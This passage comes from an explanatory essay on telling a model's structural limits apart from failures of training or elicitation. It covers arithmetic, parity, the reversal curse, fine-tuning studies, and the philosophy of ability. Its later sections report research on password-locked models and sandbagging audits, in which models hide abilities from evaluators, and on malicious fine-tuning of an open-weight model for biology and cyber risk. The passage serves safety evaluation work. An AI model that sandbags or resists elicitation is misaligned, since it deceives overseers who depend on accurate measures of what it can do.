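$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k/10 \rfloor$$

where *r*ₖ is the carry and *r*₋₁ is 0. For 12 × 34, the running sums ĉₖ are 8, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 3 plus a carry of 1, which gives 408. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits, four directly and six through the carry.

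Bai and colleagues looked inside the successful model to see how it combined these products. In the first layer, each attention head draws on one pair of digits and stores information about their product at the current position. Before the model writes each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored information needed for it. The researchers could recover the running sum from the model's internal activity with a linear formula, but the same method worked much less well on the model that had failed. In the failed model, changing some of the earlier digits of the question also had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer.

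This suggested a repair. Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer architecture and the ordinary examples, but added an objective that rewards two heads in the second layer for predicting ĉₖ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the answer, the second is the squared error in the running sum, and λ sets the balance between them. This change alone raised accuracy from about 1% to 99%. The architecture could therefore already represent the solution, and the earlier training had settled at a *local optimum*, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss.

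The repair also gives the model a hint about how to multiply, by showing which intermediate result to look for. The running sums add no new facts, since anyone can calculate them from the original examples. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their objective works only for this task. Ordinary training also does not always fail so badly, and they cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95%.

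*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that multiplication needs distant digits only because people write the numbers in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, the same calculation needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights can do it. This is a good reason not to treat the difficulty as inherent to multiplication. But the grid model also uses a different architecture, so its success doesn't explain why a transformer learns from one training objective and not from another.

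### Why intermediate steps help

The model that scored 100% began by writing out every step of the calculation. The researchers then removed eight tokens of working from the training examples at each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. By the end, the model could do the whole calculation without writing out any steps.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues proved in *Learning through Internalization* (2026) that this can work for a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model isn't told which. The task gives gradient descent very little information about which bits count. If 10 of 100 bits count, there are about 17 trillion possible selections, and on random strings, a selection with only nine of the ten correct bits predicts the answer no better than chance.

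Written steps provide that missing reward. The model can first learn to identify one relevant bit, then update the result with the next. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the task when given all the steps and still solves it after the steps are removed one at a time. Learning the same solution directly from questions and answers is computationally hard. The learning result is consistent with the proof that one layer can't compute ordinary parity, because a parity of a few selected bits is much less sensitive to changes in the input.

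*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes how revealing a single step of a solution can reduce the training a model needs. Researchers conjecture that, for some networks, the number of training steps needed to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *d* grows at least as fast as *d*ᵏ⁻¹ (for *k* of 2 or more). With 100 bits, this lower bound is proportional to 10,000 for a parity of three bits and 100 for a parity of two. Revealing part of the solution can turn the three-bit problem into the two-bit one.

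Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total that starts again from zero at a fixed number, like a clock. As they removed the written steps, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution. They suggest that the models replaced the step-by-step procedure with a shortcut that works on typical inputs. An evaluator who repairs a failure by training a model this way should therefore also test it on unusual inputs.

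Shortcuts can also prevent a model from learning a pattern. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained transformers on parities together with simpler clues to the answer. The models handled noisy data very well, but often failed to learn certain highly complex patterns when a shortcut was present. Removing the shortcut from the training data may then help more than adding examples.

### Learning a fact in one direction

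Sometimes a model meets its training objective and still fails. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts that link a person's name to a description. In one run, the 350-million-weight version gave the right name for a description 99.9% of the time when the training text had put the description first, but 0.0% of the time when the text had put the name first.

Next-token training explains much of this failure. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but no part of the loss measures whether A becomes more likely after B, however many times the model sees the sentence. The failure is therefore different from the one in multiplication, where the model couldn't fit its training examples.

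The same models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. After three solved examples, versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion weights did so correctly between 96.67 and 100% of the time. The architecture can evidently use a fact in either direction when it is in the input. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) is a controlled study of this contrast between learning from the prompt and learning through the weights.

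Changing the training data can also repair the failure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, while keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same total compute. The reversal curse is therefore an acquisition limit if the training data can include both directions.

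That doesn't explain why transformers don't make the connection themselves. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) looks for the cause in a limitation of transformers, while Golovneva and colleagues emphasise that most facts are too rare to appear in both orders, even in trillions of tokens. The problem was still present in the strong models that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested in 2026.

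### Limits in the present weights

How easily a model learns can also depend on its earlier training, even when the architecture is the same. In Mao and colleagues' work, two OLMo checkpoints with the same architecture and starting score gained very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning.

A model may just need more training. Power, Burda and colleagues described an extreme case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with some entries missing. In one experiment, a model got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the missing entries. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. An evaluator who stopped after 10,000 steps would have seen only memorisation, although the model later generalised with the same architecture and data.

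More training can also make later learning harder. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of object. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task, although the tasks had not become harder. Resetting a few little-used units at a time preserved the networks' ability to learn, which indicates that the problem lay in the weights they had accumulated.

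Language models can have a related problem after long pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight OLMo model. After the same fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining continues, so that fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has already learned. The loss was small, as was the model, and the result doesn't mean that long pretraining is generally a mistake.

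An evaluator can test whether the final weights are the obstacle by giving the same training to an earlier checkpoint or to a new model with the same architecture. If either learns the task, the architecture did not cause the failure. Someone who has only the final weights may still be unable to fix the failure with a reasonable amount of training.

### Examples that fine-tuning leaves unlearned

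Average scores can hide failures of this kind in an otherwise successful training run. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on their training examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed on 15.3% of these examples on average.

To compare different kinds of answer, the researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the training answer as the correct option. They counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the right option in fewer than 20% of its five attempts, which means it never picked it. A model that guessed among four options would be wrong all five times on 24% of examples, but Xue and colleagues report that repeated runs identified the same examples. The multiple-choice format is a bigger concern, because a model may be able to write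 the answer it learned and still choose the wrong option, which would be an elicitation failure.

Xue and colleagues propose five causes and test a remedy for each. The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, for Qwen and LLaMA models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

| Proposed cause | Remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original model lacks background knowledge | More pretraining on relevant documents, then repeat the fine-tuning | 9.4 to 14.1 |
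| The original model confidently believes something else | More pretraining on verified sources | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Training examples contradict each other | Remove wrong examples and keep the remaining conflicts in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later examples displace earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from subsets whose scores fall | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Rare or complex examples need more training | Add passes until the validation score stops improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

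The first and last causes are both acquisition limits. In the first, longer fine-tuning brought only marginal gains because the examples assumed knowledge that they didn't supply. In the last, the limit comes from the amount of exposure rather than its content. Displacement of earlier examples is closer to an optimisation failure, since training on the same data in a different order helps. On summarisation, for instance, reordering raised a measure of overlap with the reference text from 0.41 to 0.53 for the first tenth of the examples. Contradictory examples are partly a fault in the data, since no model should be expected to learn two incompatible answers to the same question.

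The remedies are weaker evidence for the causes than they may appear in the table. Xue and colleagues mostly report accuracy on whole benchmarks or datasets, which doesn't show how many of the unlearned examples the model learned after each remedy. They also use much the same extra pretraining for missing knowledge and mistaken beliefs, so an improvement doesn't show which of the two was the cause. A more direct test would apply each remedy to examples from all five groups. The proposed causes would be much more convincing if shuffling the data mainly helped with examples that later training had displaced, and relevant documents mainly helped with examples for which the model lacked background knowledge.

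## When is a failure to improve under training good evidence of a limit?

When an evaluator trains a model on a task it has failed and the score doesn't improve, the result covers only the training the evaluator tried. A claim that the model can't learn the task is about every method that fits the budget. In Mao and colleagues' terms, the claim is that reachability is below the pass mark. That requires an upper bound on reachability, but each training run gives a lower bound, because an untried method might do better. Failed runs can only make it less likely that a successful method exists, by an amount that depends on how the evaluator chose the runs.

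To be persuasive, a negative result needs a training method that has been shown to work. Evaluators should check that the same code and similar settings can teach a comparable task, since a bug could otherwise look like a limit of the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, difficult to get working and relied on other methods, so a lack of improvement in their PPO runs would not have been evidence about the model.

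Even a working method can fail on a particular task, so the evaluator needs to try several methods, each with different settings. Bai and colleagues' small transformer learned multiplication only after they changed the training method. The amount of data and the number of training steps also have to be large enough, because models can succeed late in training, as they did in the grokking experiments. The test must be able to detect the gain that the extra training could plausibly produce. Finally, the evaluator has to report the number of examples and training steps, along with the methods and settings tried.

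### Gains too small for the test

Extra data often brings gains that disappear in the noise of a test. Suppose a model's error rate falls with the number of training examples *n* as

$$E(n) = E_1\left(\frac{n}{n_1}\right)^{-0.1}$$

where *E*₁ is the error rate after *n*₁ examples. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2⁻⁰·¹, or 0.933, so an error rate of 60% falls to 56%. On a test of 100 items, the standard error of such a score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. An evaluator who tested the two models on separate sets of 100 items would have about a 9% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, each set would need about 2,400 items. Yet the curve is far from flat, since a thousandfold increase in data would halve the error to 30%.

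Testing the model on the same items before and after training makes small gains easier to detect, because only the items whose results change affect the comparison. If 8% of the answers go from wrong to right and 4% go from right to wrong, about 600 items are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

Extending a short learning curve to larger amounts of data is risky even with a very precise test. The table compares the curve above with a second curve, 40 + 20(*n*/1,000)⁻⁰·⁴, which levels off at an error rate of 40%.

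| Training examples | Error with no floor | Error with a floor at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2,000 | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| 4,000 | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| 8,000 | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| 64,000 | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 41.3% |

Up to 8,000 examples, the curves never differ by more than about 0.8 points. Distinguishing them at 2,000 examples would take roughly 30,000 test items. It would be much easier to train on 64,000 examples, where the curves are about 4 points apart. An evaluator who stops at 8,000 and reports a floor has chosen one of two curves that fit equally well. Neither curve allows for a sudden improvement after a long plateau, as in grokking.

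### A plateau at 48.6%

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau of the kind that evaluators often attribute to a model's size. The paper, from the company Fastino Labs, describes a system that fine-tunes small models automatically. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, selects training data and settings, trains the small model, examines its errors and tries again. In one experiment, the small model was Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, and the task was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score rose from roughly zero to 44.0% by the third round, but the best result in nine rounds was 48.6%. Claude attributed the remaining errors to the limited knowledge of a model this small.

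That explanation is plausible, since small models do know fewer obscure facts, but the training could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge. The best run used 3,000 examples, and a training question about a Norwegian painter doesn't help with a held-out question about a river in Peru. Once the model had learned to give short answers in the right format, more examples would add little, and the score would level off whether or not the weights had room for more facts.

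At Allen-Zhu and Li's best figure of 2 bits per weight, such a model could store about 120 million of their short biographies. It would store fewer facts after training on ordinary text, so this estimate doesn't show that the model had spare capacity, but an evaluator can't assume it was full.

The search was also fairly narrow. The system trained the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Atreja and colleagues report that one learning rate gave 46.0% and another 48.6%, a difference that would not be statistically significant on a test of 1,000 questions. They report no TriviaQA run with a larger Llama model, which would have been the most direct test of whether size was the cause.

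On two other tasks in the same paper, someone who had stopped a round earlier could have mistaken a plateau for a limit set by the model's size. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same 3-billion-weight model had reached 61.3% after training on more examples. It then rose to 68.6% when the training answers included step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and later to 72.6%. On GSM8K, it scored 30 to 40% over several rounds with up to five passes through the data, then 43.7% with two passes and a suitable batch size.

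The system can lower its target and stop early when Claude judges that the remaining failures come from the model's limited capacity. This saves computing time, but if Claude is wrong, the system can stop a search that might have revealed the mistake.

In another experiment, the same model reached 76.1% on TriviaQA questions that the researchers had altered to resemble messy user requests. They warn against comparing this score with the earlier one because the tests differ. The altered questions also included duplicates, which may have made the second test easier if copies were in both the training and test data. Still, anyone who takes 48.6% as the limit of a 3-billion-weight model has to explain why the score changes so much with the training and the test. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that nine rounds of fine-tuning on a few thousand questions did not get this model past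 48.6% on the first test.

### Trying the method on a planted ability

An evaluator can find out how often a training method misses an ability by trying the method on models known to have that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models, called *password-locked models*, by fine-tuning them to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, taking the score with the password as the target.

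They planted the abilities to program, do mathematics, criticise faulty code and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, mostly in models with about 7 billion weights. The table shows how well different kinds of training recovered these abilities.

| Training | Ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of long answers | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Good demonstrations of MMLU answers | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
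| Demonstrations by a weaker model | Only part of it, however many examples |
| Reinforcement learning from fairly good first answers | Most of it |
| Reinforcement learning from very poor first answers | Little or none in some cases |

All the shortfalls in the table are false negatives, since the researchers knew that the model had the ability. Weak demonstrations may also have caused false negatives in a real evaluation. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If the earlier model often made mistakes, the training might have left much of Claude 3's ability hidden.

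Reinforcement learning failed because the model's first answers included too few correct ones to select. In one of the methods, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated the cycle up to 50 times. In mathematics, hardly any of the first answers were correct, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the subject.

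Demonstrations can also come from the wrong task. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered the ability in the others if the password had locked them all. Training on a subject that the lock didn't cover was much less effective. A failure to improve is therefore stronger evidence of a limit if the evaluator trained the model on the failed task itself rather than a similar one.

A planted ability may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one aspect of this with very small transformers and found that those that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it through later fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made planted abilities harder to recover by training models to disrupt their own internal processing when the password was missing.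 Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. An evaluator who had checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much.

### When an honest model improves

Training can also produce the opposite error, by raising the score of a model that wasn't hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied both errors in a contest between two teams. A model is *sandbagging* when it conceals what it can do. The red team prepared two password-locked models that sandbagged and three honest ones. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which they underperformed. To make this harder, the red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

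At first the blue team could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, in the hope that only a sandbagger would improve much, but the honest models often improved just as much. The blue team was 95% sure that one honest model was sandbagging, although this model was a copy of the small Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

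The blue team then received permission to train the models. It mainly fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution for many passes and kept the version with the highest score. This exposed Cedar, which had been sandbagging on most of the tests, and raised its score above the one it reached with its password. The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on computer-security challenges, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on them. The team finished with two correct judgements out of five. When the researchers trained Oak on these challenges after the contest, its score rose by about 35 points.

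Oak's password had raised its score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the planted failure. Honest models also improved, one by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always made the same moves, so a model could succeed by copying the game in the demonstration.

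Choosing the best-scoring of many versions can make the gain from training look larger than it is. If ten versions had equal ability and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score would overstate the true score by about 8 points on average. Successive versions from one training run are similar, so the overstatement is probably smaller in practice. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of items and reporting its score on another.

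False alarms matter most when few models are sandbagging. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, and training raises the scores of all 20 and of one in five honest models. Only 20 of the 216 models that improved, or about 9%, would be sandbagging. A measure such as excess description length might help by showing how much information the training had to add.

For a safety evaluation, though, it may not matter whether a gain comes from a hidden ability or a newly learned one. If a single example raises an honest model's score by 10 points, someone who wants to misuse the model can get the same gain. The evaluator should then use the higher score to estimate the danger, without concluding that the model was hiding an ability.

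Other kinds of training worked less well. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not improve either sandbagger. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, but it isn't reliable against a model that underperforms on only one kind of task. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the evaluated task itself, but they caution that their results come from ten models and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main contest also started from the same Llama model, and neither had any disposition to resist training. A model that did resist could fail to improve even under a method that had recovered every planted ability.

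### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Developers rely on negative results when they decide whether to release a model. The stakes are especially high for an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

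The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with access to a command line and a web browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

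OpenAI's safety rules set a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company had already judged an earlier model, o3, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it was one point ahead. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity it stayed below o3 on every test, and its small gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

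This negative result meets several of the conditions for a persuasive one. The researchers used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so there is little doubt that it works. They described the attacker's budget, at least roughly. They also tried other methods in cybersecurity, including fine-tuning on successful solutions by a precursor of o3 and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than 4 percentage points. Repeated attempts did help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

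The successful training in biology is a weaker check on the cybersecurity result than it seems. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from web browsing, neither of which helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the tasks and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Many failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. This suggests more hacking exercises of the same kind would not have helped much, but a better harness might have.

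Some of the tests couldn't have shown a moderate improvement. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. A model can become much more capable and still score zero if it has to complete a long attack without a mistake. Scores for each stage of the attack would have been more informative.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons why they may have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their harness was simple, although earlier work had improved results by dividing tasks among several agents. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and an attacker might gain something by restoring it. They found some evidence that this gain would not come easily, because the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general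 ability but had trained without the same reduction in biological data.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 provides a safety margin without requiring an exact score at which a model becomes dangerous. But the comparison relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 and on tests, most of which OpenAI describes as harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. An error in either would affect the conclusion about gpt-oss, however thoroughly the researchers trained it.

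### What an argument from inability may claim

An *argument from inability*, which holds that a model is safe enough to release because it can't do the harmful thing, doesn't require a structural limit. If an attacker would need 50 million dollars' worth of training to teach a model a dangerous skill, the failure is an acquisition limit, but it still protects against attackers with one million dollars. The argument requires evaluators to train the model with a budget that covers the attackers in question, and to give evidence that they used it at least as well as those attackers would.

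Rules on elicitation increasingly reflect this. Taylor and colleagues note that developers' safety plans commonly use evaluations of dangerous abilities to decide when to add safeguards. By 2024, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, major AI companies planned to include fine-tuning in those evaluations. OpenAI now accepts that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. The European Union's code of practice expects elicitation to match what potential misusers could do, so a developer who tests an open-weight model only with prompts would struggle to meet it.

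Skilled researchers with full access to gpt-oss, a budget in the millions and the methods of mid-2025 did not bring the model to the High level on the available tests. This supports the claim that attackers with fewer resources were unlikely to do so soon, but not that nobody could ever do it.

The claim weakens as training gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every year, the same budget would buy eight times as much training after three years. On the earlier curve without a floor, eight times as much data would lower an error rate of 60% to 49%. New training methods and harnesses could produce larger changes, and no learning curve measured today would predict them.

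A developer can deal with this by giving the argument an expiry date, and by repeating the tests sooner if a new method works well on similar models. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. Neither is possible once people have downloaded the weights, so the margin at release has to allow for several years of better training methods. Wallace and colleagues add that it isn't enough to compare each open model with the ones already available, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

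## Is there a sharp line between the two kinds of limit?

The same failure can be an acquisition limit for one kind of training and a structural limit for another. Evaluators can handle this by stating which kind of training they mean. There are three arguments that the line stays blurred even then: experiments can never establish a structural limit, enough training turns a model into a different model, and every failure has causes in both design and experience. Philosophers have argued over similar questions about human abilities for much longer, and some of their distinctions also apply to models.

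### Two ways of being unable

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes two senses of being able to know something. A person who has never studied grammar is able to know it in the sense that humans can learn it, but they would first need to be taught. A person who has studied grammar can use it at will unless something prevents them. A model with an acquisition limit resembles the first person, and a model with an elicitation failure resembles the second when something prevents them from using what they know. A structural limit is closer to the case of a stone, which can't know grammar in either sense.

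The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racket has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racket, she has only the general ability. Both cases fall under Aristotle's second sense, because she has already learned to serve. Someone who has never played has neither ability, and the distinction leaves open whether lessons would help.

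Psychologists separate competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should do the same when they compare people with machines, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Infants, for instance, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They may drop the toys because they can't control their hands well. An English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge itself. That person could still learn Mandarin, so a lack of competence can be an acquisition limit rather than a structural one.

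According to the conditional analysis, the best-known philosophical theory of ability, people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. It is unclear what trying means for a language model. Philosophers who have adapted the theory to models look at how the output changes when the question changes. In the earlier item, Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750. A network that compares quantities should change its answer if 750 becomes 250, and keep it if "less than" becomes "under". A network that only reacts to the phrase "less than" would do the opposite, so even its correct answers would be poor evidence of an ability to compare.

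One well-known problem with the conditional analysis arises when training has stopped a model from ever attempting a task, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it is doubtful that a model that can't try is able to do the task.

### Can failed training establish a structural limit?

The argument about evidence has three premises:

1. A structural limit is a failure that persists under every exposure of the stated kind.
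2. Experiments test only some of those exposures.
3. An untested exposure might succeed where the tested ones failed.

Failed training therefore never establishes a structural limit. The premises are hard to dispute, but they apply to any general claim based only on experiments, and scientists provisionally accept many such claims.

Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when they grow up around English speakers. This might be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never mastered the grammar. Firestone concludes only that we might "feel safer" in denying that chimpanzees have the competence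 for language. That level of confidence is about right, because the experiment ruled out the vocal tract as the explanation but didn't rule out others, such as the teaching method or something peculiar to Nim.

The best reply to the argument is that evaluators don't have to rely on failed training. A proof like the one showing that embedding dimension limits search covers every setting of the weights. Someone still has to check that the real system meets the proof's assumptions, but that is manageable. A known mechanism can also establish a limit. The Tarn tokeniser erases the difference between two spaces and three, so no training run that keeps the tokeniser can succeed, even one that nobody has tried. If the evaluator only suspects a mechanism, the evidence is of the same kind as in the Nim case.

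Another reply is to make a narrower claim, for example that no training on 1,000 examples will remove the failure. That claim still covers far more cases than anyone could test, because there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰ ways to choose 1,000 examples from a pool of 10,000. An evaluator can test a claim about randomly chosen examples. If 60 runs on independently drawn sets all fail, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such sets would succeed. Someone skilled at choosing examples might still find one of the few sets that would.

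The argument is therefore correct about failed training, but it concerns only how we could know that a limit is structural. A model may keep failing under every exposure of a given kind even if no experiment can show that it would.

### When does training produce a different model?

The argument about identity threatens the idea of an acquisition limit:

1. Training can change any weight by any amount.
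2. Enough training could therefore give a model the weights of any other model with the same architecture.
3. If any of those models passes a test, all of them "could learn" to pass it.
4. "Could learn" then describes the architecture and says nothing about the model that failed.

A developer could overwrite a failing model's weights with those of a model that passes, and nobody would say that the failing model had learned the task. But training the failing model for long enough could produce very similar behaviour. Fine-tuning and pretraining adjust weights in the same way, so there is no obvious point at which training stops teaching the original model and starts replacing it.

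The second premise is too strong. A particular training method may fail to find good weights even when they exist, as happened when small transformers failed to learn multiplication. But this doesn't help much, because a developer can change the method or start again from random weights.

The usual reply is to limit how much training counts as learning. A limit on computation might allow 1% of what pretraining used. But Llama-3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 150 billion, which is 15 times the whole training set of the larger GPT-2 run in the grammar experiments. A limit on the number of examples has a similar problem, since one example can be a single word or an entire textbook.

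The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, although limiting that number looks more promising because a few weights can't store much. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. If a developer doubles the weights and bias feeding into such a unit and halves the weights on its output, the network still computes the same function. Doing this throughout a layer changes thousands of weights without changing the model's behaviour. In another network, changing one weight might switch on a procedure that was already there.

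Li and Liu identify one boundary that doesn't depend on a chosen number. In their mathematics, training strengthens answers that the original model could already give, and the description breaks down when the original probability of the right answer is exactly zero. The size of the change that training must make to a nearly certain answer is about

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_0}$$

bits, where *p*₀ is the answer's original probability. That is 20 bits for a probability of one in a million and 199 bits for 10⁻⁶⁰. The change grows smoothly and becomes infinite only at zero. Almost nothing a language model could write lies beyond this boundary, which is why Li and Liu fall back on finite budgets. They stress that a behaviour outside a model's reach isn't "impossible forever".

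The nature of the model doesn't determine a budget, but the purpose of an evaluation can. A developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with a million dollars has a good reason to stop at that amount. The choice would be arbitrary only if the developer presented the result as a fact about the model for all purposes. The boundary between teaching a model and replacing it is vague, but there are clear cases on both sides. Using twenty examples to teach a model an answer format doesn't make it a new model in any useful sense, but overwriting all its weights does.

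### What counts as the model?

The argument about identity also depends on knowing what counts as the model, which could be a particular set of weights, the architecture, or the whole system with its notes and tools. GPT-5.4's attempts at the programming language Brainfuck, in experiments by Sharma and colleagues, are a hard case for all three definitions. The model solved 2.5% of the 80 problems from the prompt alone, but 98.8% in a harness with an interpreter and saved files.

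If a model is defined as a set of weights, the same model produced both scores, so the failure at 2.5% was not a structural limit for practice in that harness. Under this definition, strictly speaking, the original model also learns nothing from fine-tuning. The developer still has the original file, which still fails, and the improved model is a successor with different weights.

If "the model" instead means the architecture, it includes every possible setting of the weights, even the random ones from before training. Some setting would almost certainly solve the 80 problems, if only by memorising 80 programs, so hardly any failure on a finite test would count as structural. This definition suits proofs, which are about architectures, but it doesn't help predict what GPT-5.4 will do.

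On the third definition, the scores belong to different models, because adding an interpreter is a redesign. The system without one might well have had a structural limit. But this definition has trouble with saved notes, because if every note is part of the model, the system becomes a new model each time it writes one and can never learn. GPT-6 Astra may have saved a note about the overpowered card in EBR-bench, and it would be strange to say that the note created a new model. It makes more sense to treat the note-taking software as part of the system and the notes as the result of experience.

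The Stanford Encyclopedia's distinction between narrow and wide abilities fits these cases well. Two people with identical internal constitutions have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities also depend on their surroundings. A developer can make actual duplicates of a language model by copying a file. Two copies of GPT-5.4 have the same narrow abilities, but a copy with an interpreter has wide abilities that a copy without one lacks.

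Some philosophers treat whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests as part of the model. That seems the best general rule, because it stops evaluators from counting the same tool as part of the model in one comparison and as practice in another. Evaluators can still choose what to hold fixed based on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about stolen weights should test them with the best available harness, since a thief can use one too. A customer who buys a finished service can't change its software, so they should test the system as sold.

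### Can one failure have one cause?

The remaining argument is that the label is arbitrary when changing either the model's design or its experience would remove the failure, because there is then no reason to call one of them the real cause. This happens in many cases, since a model's output depends on its architecture, training and input together.

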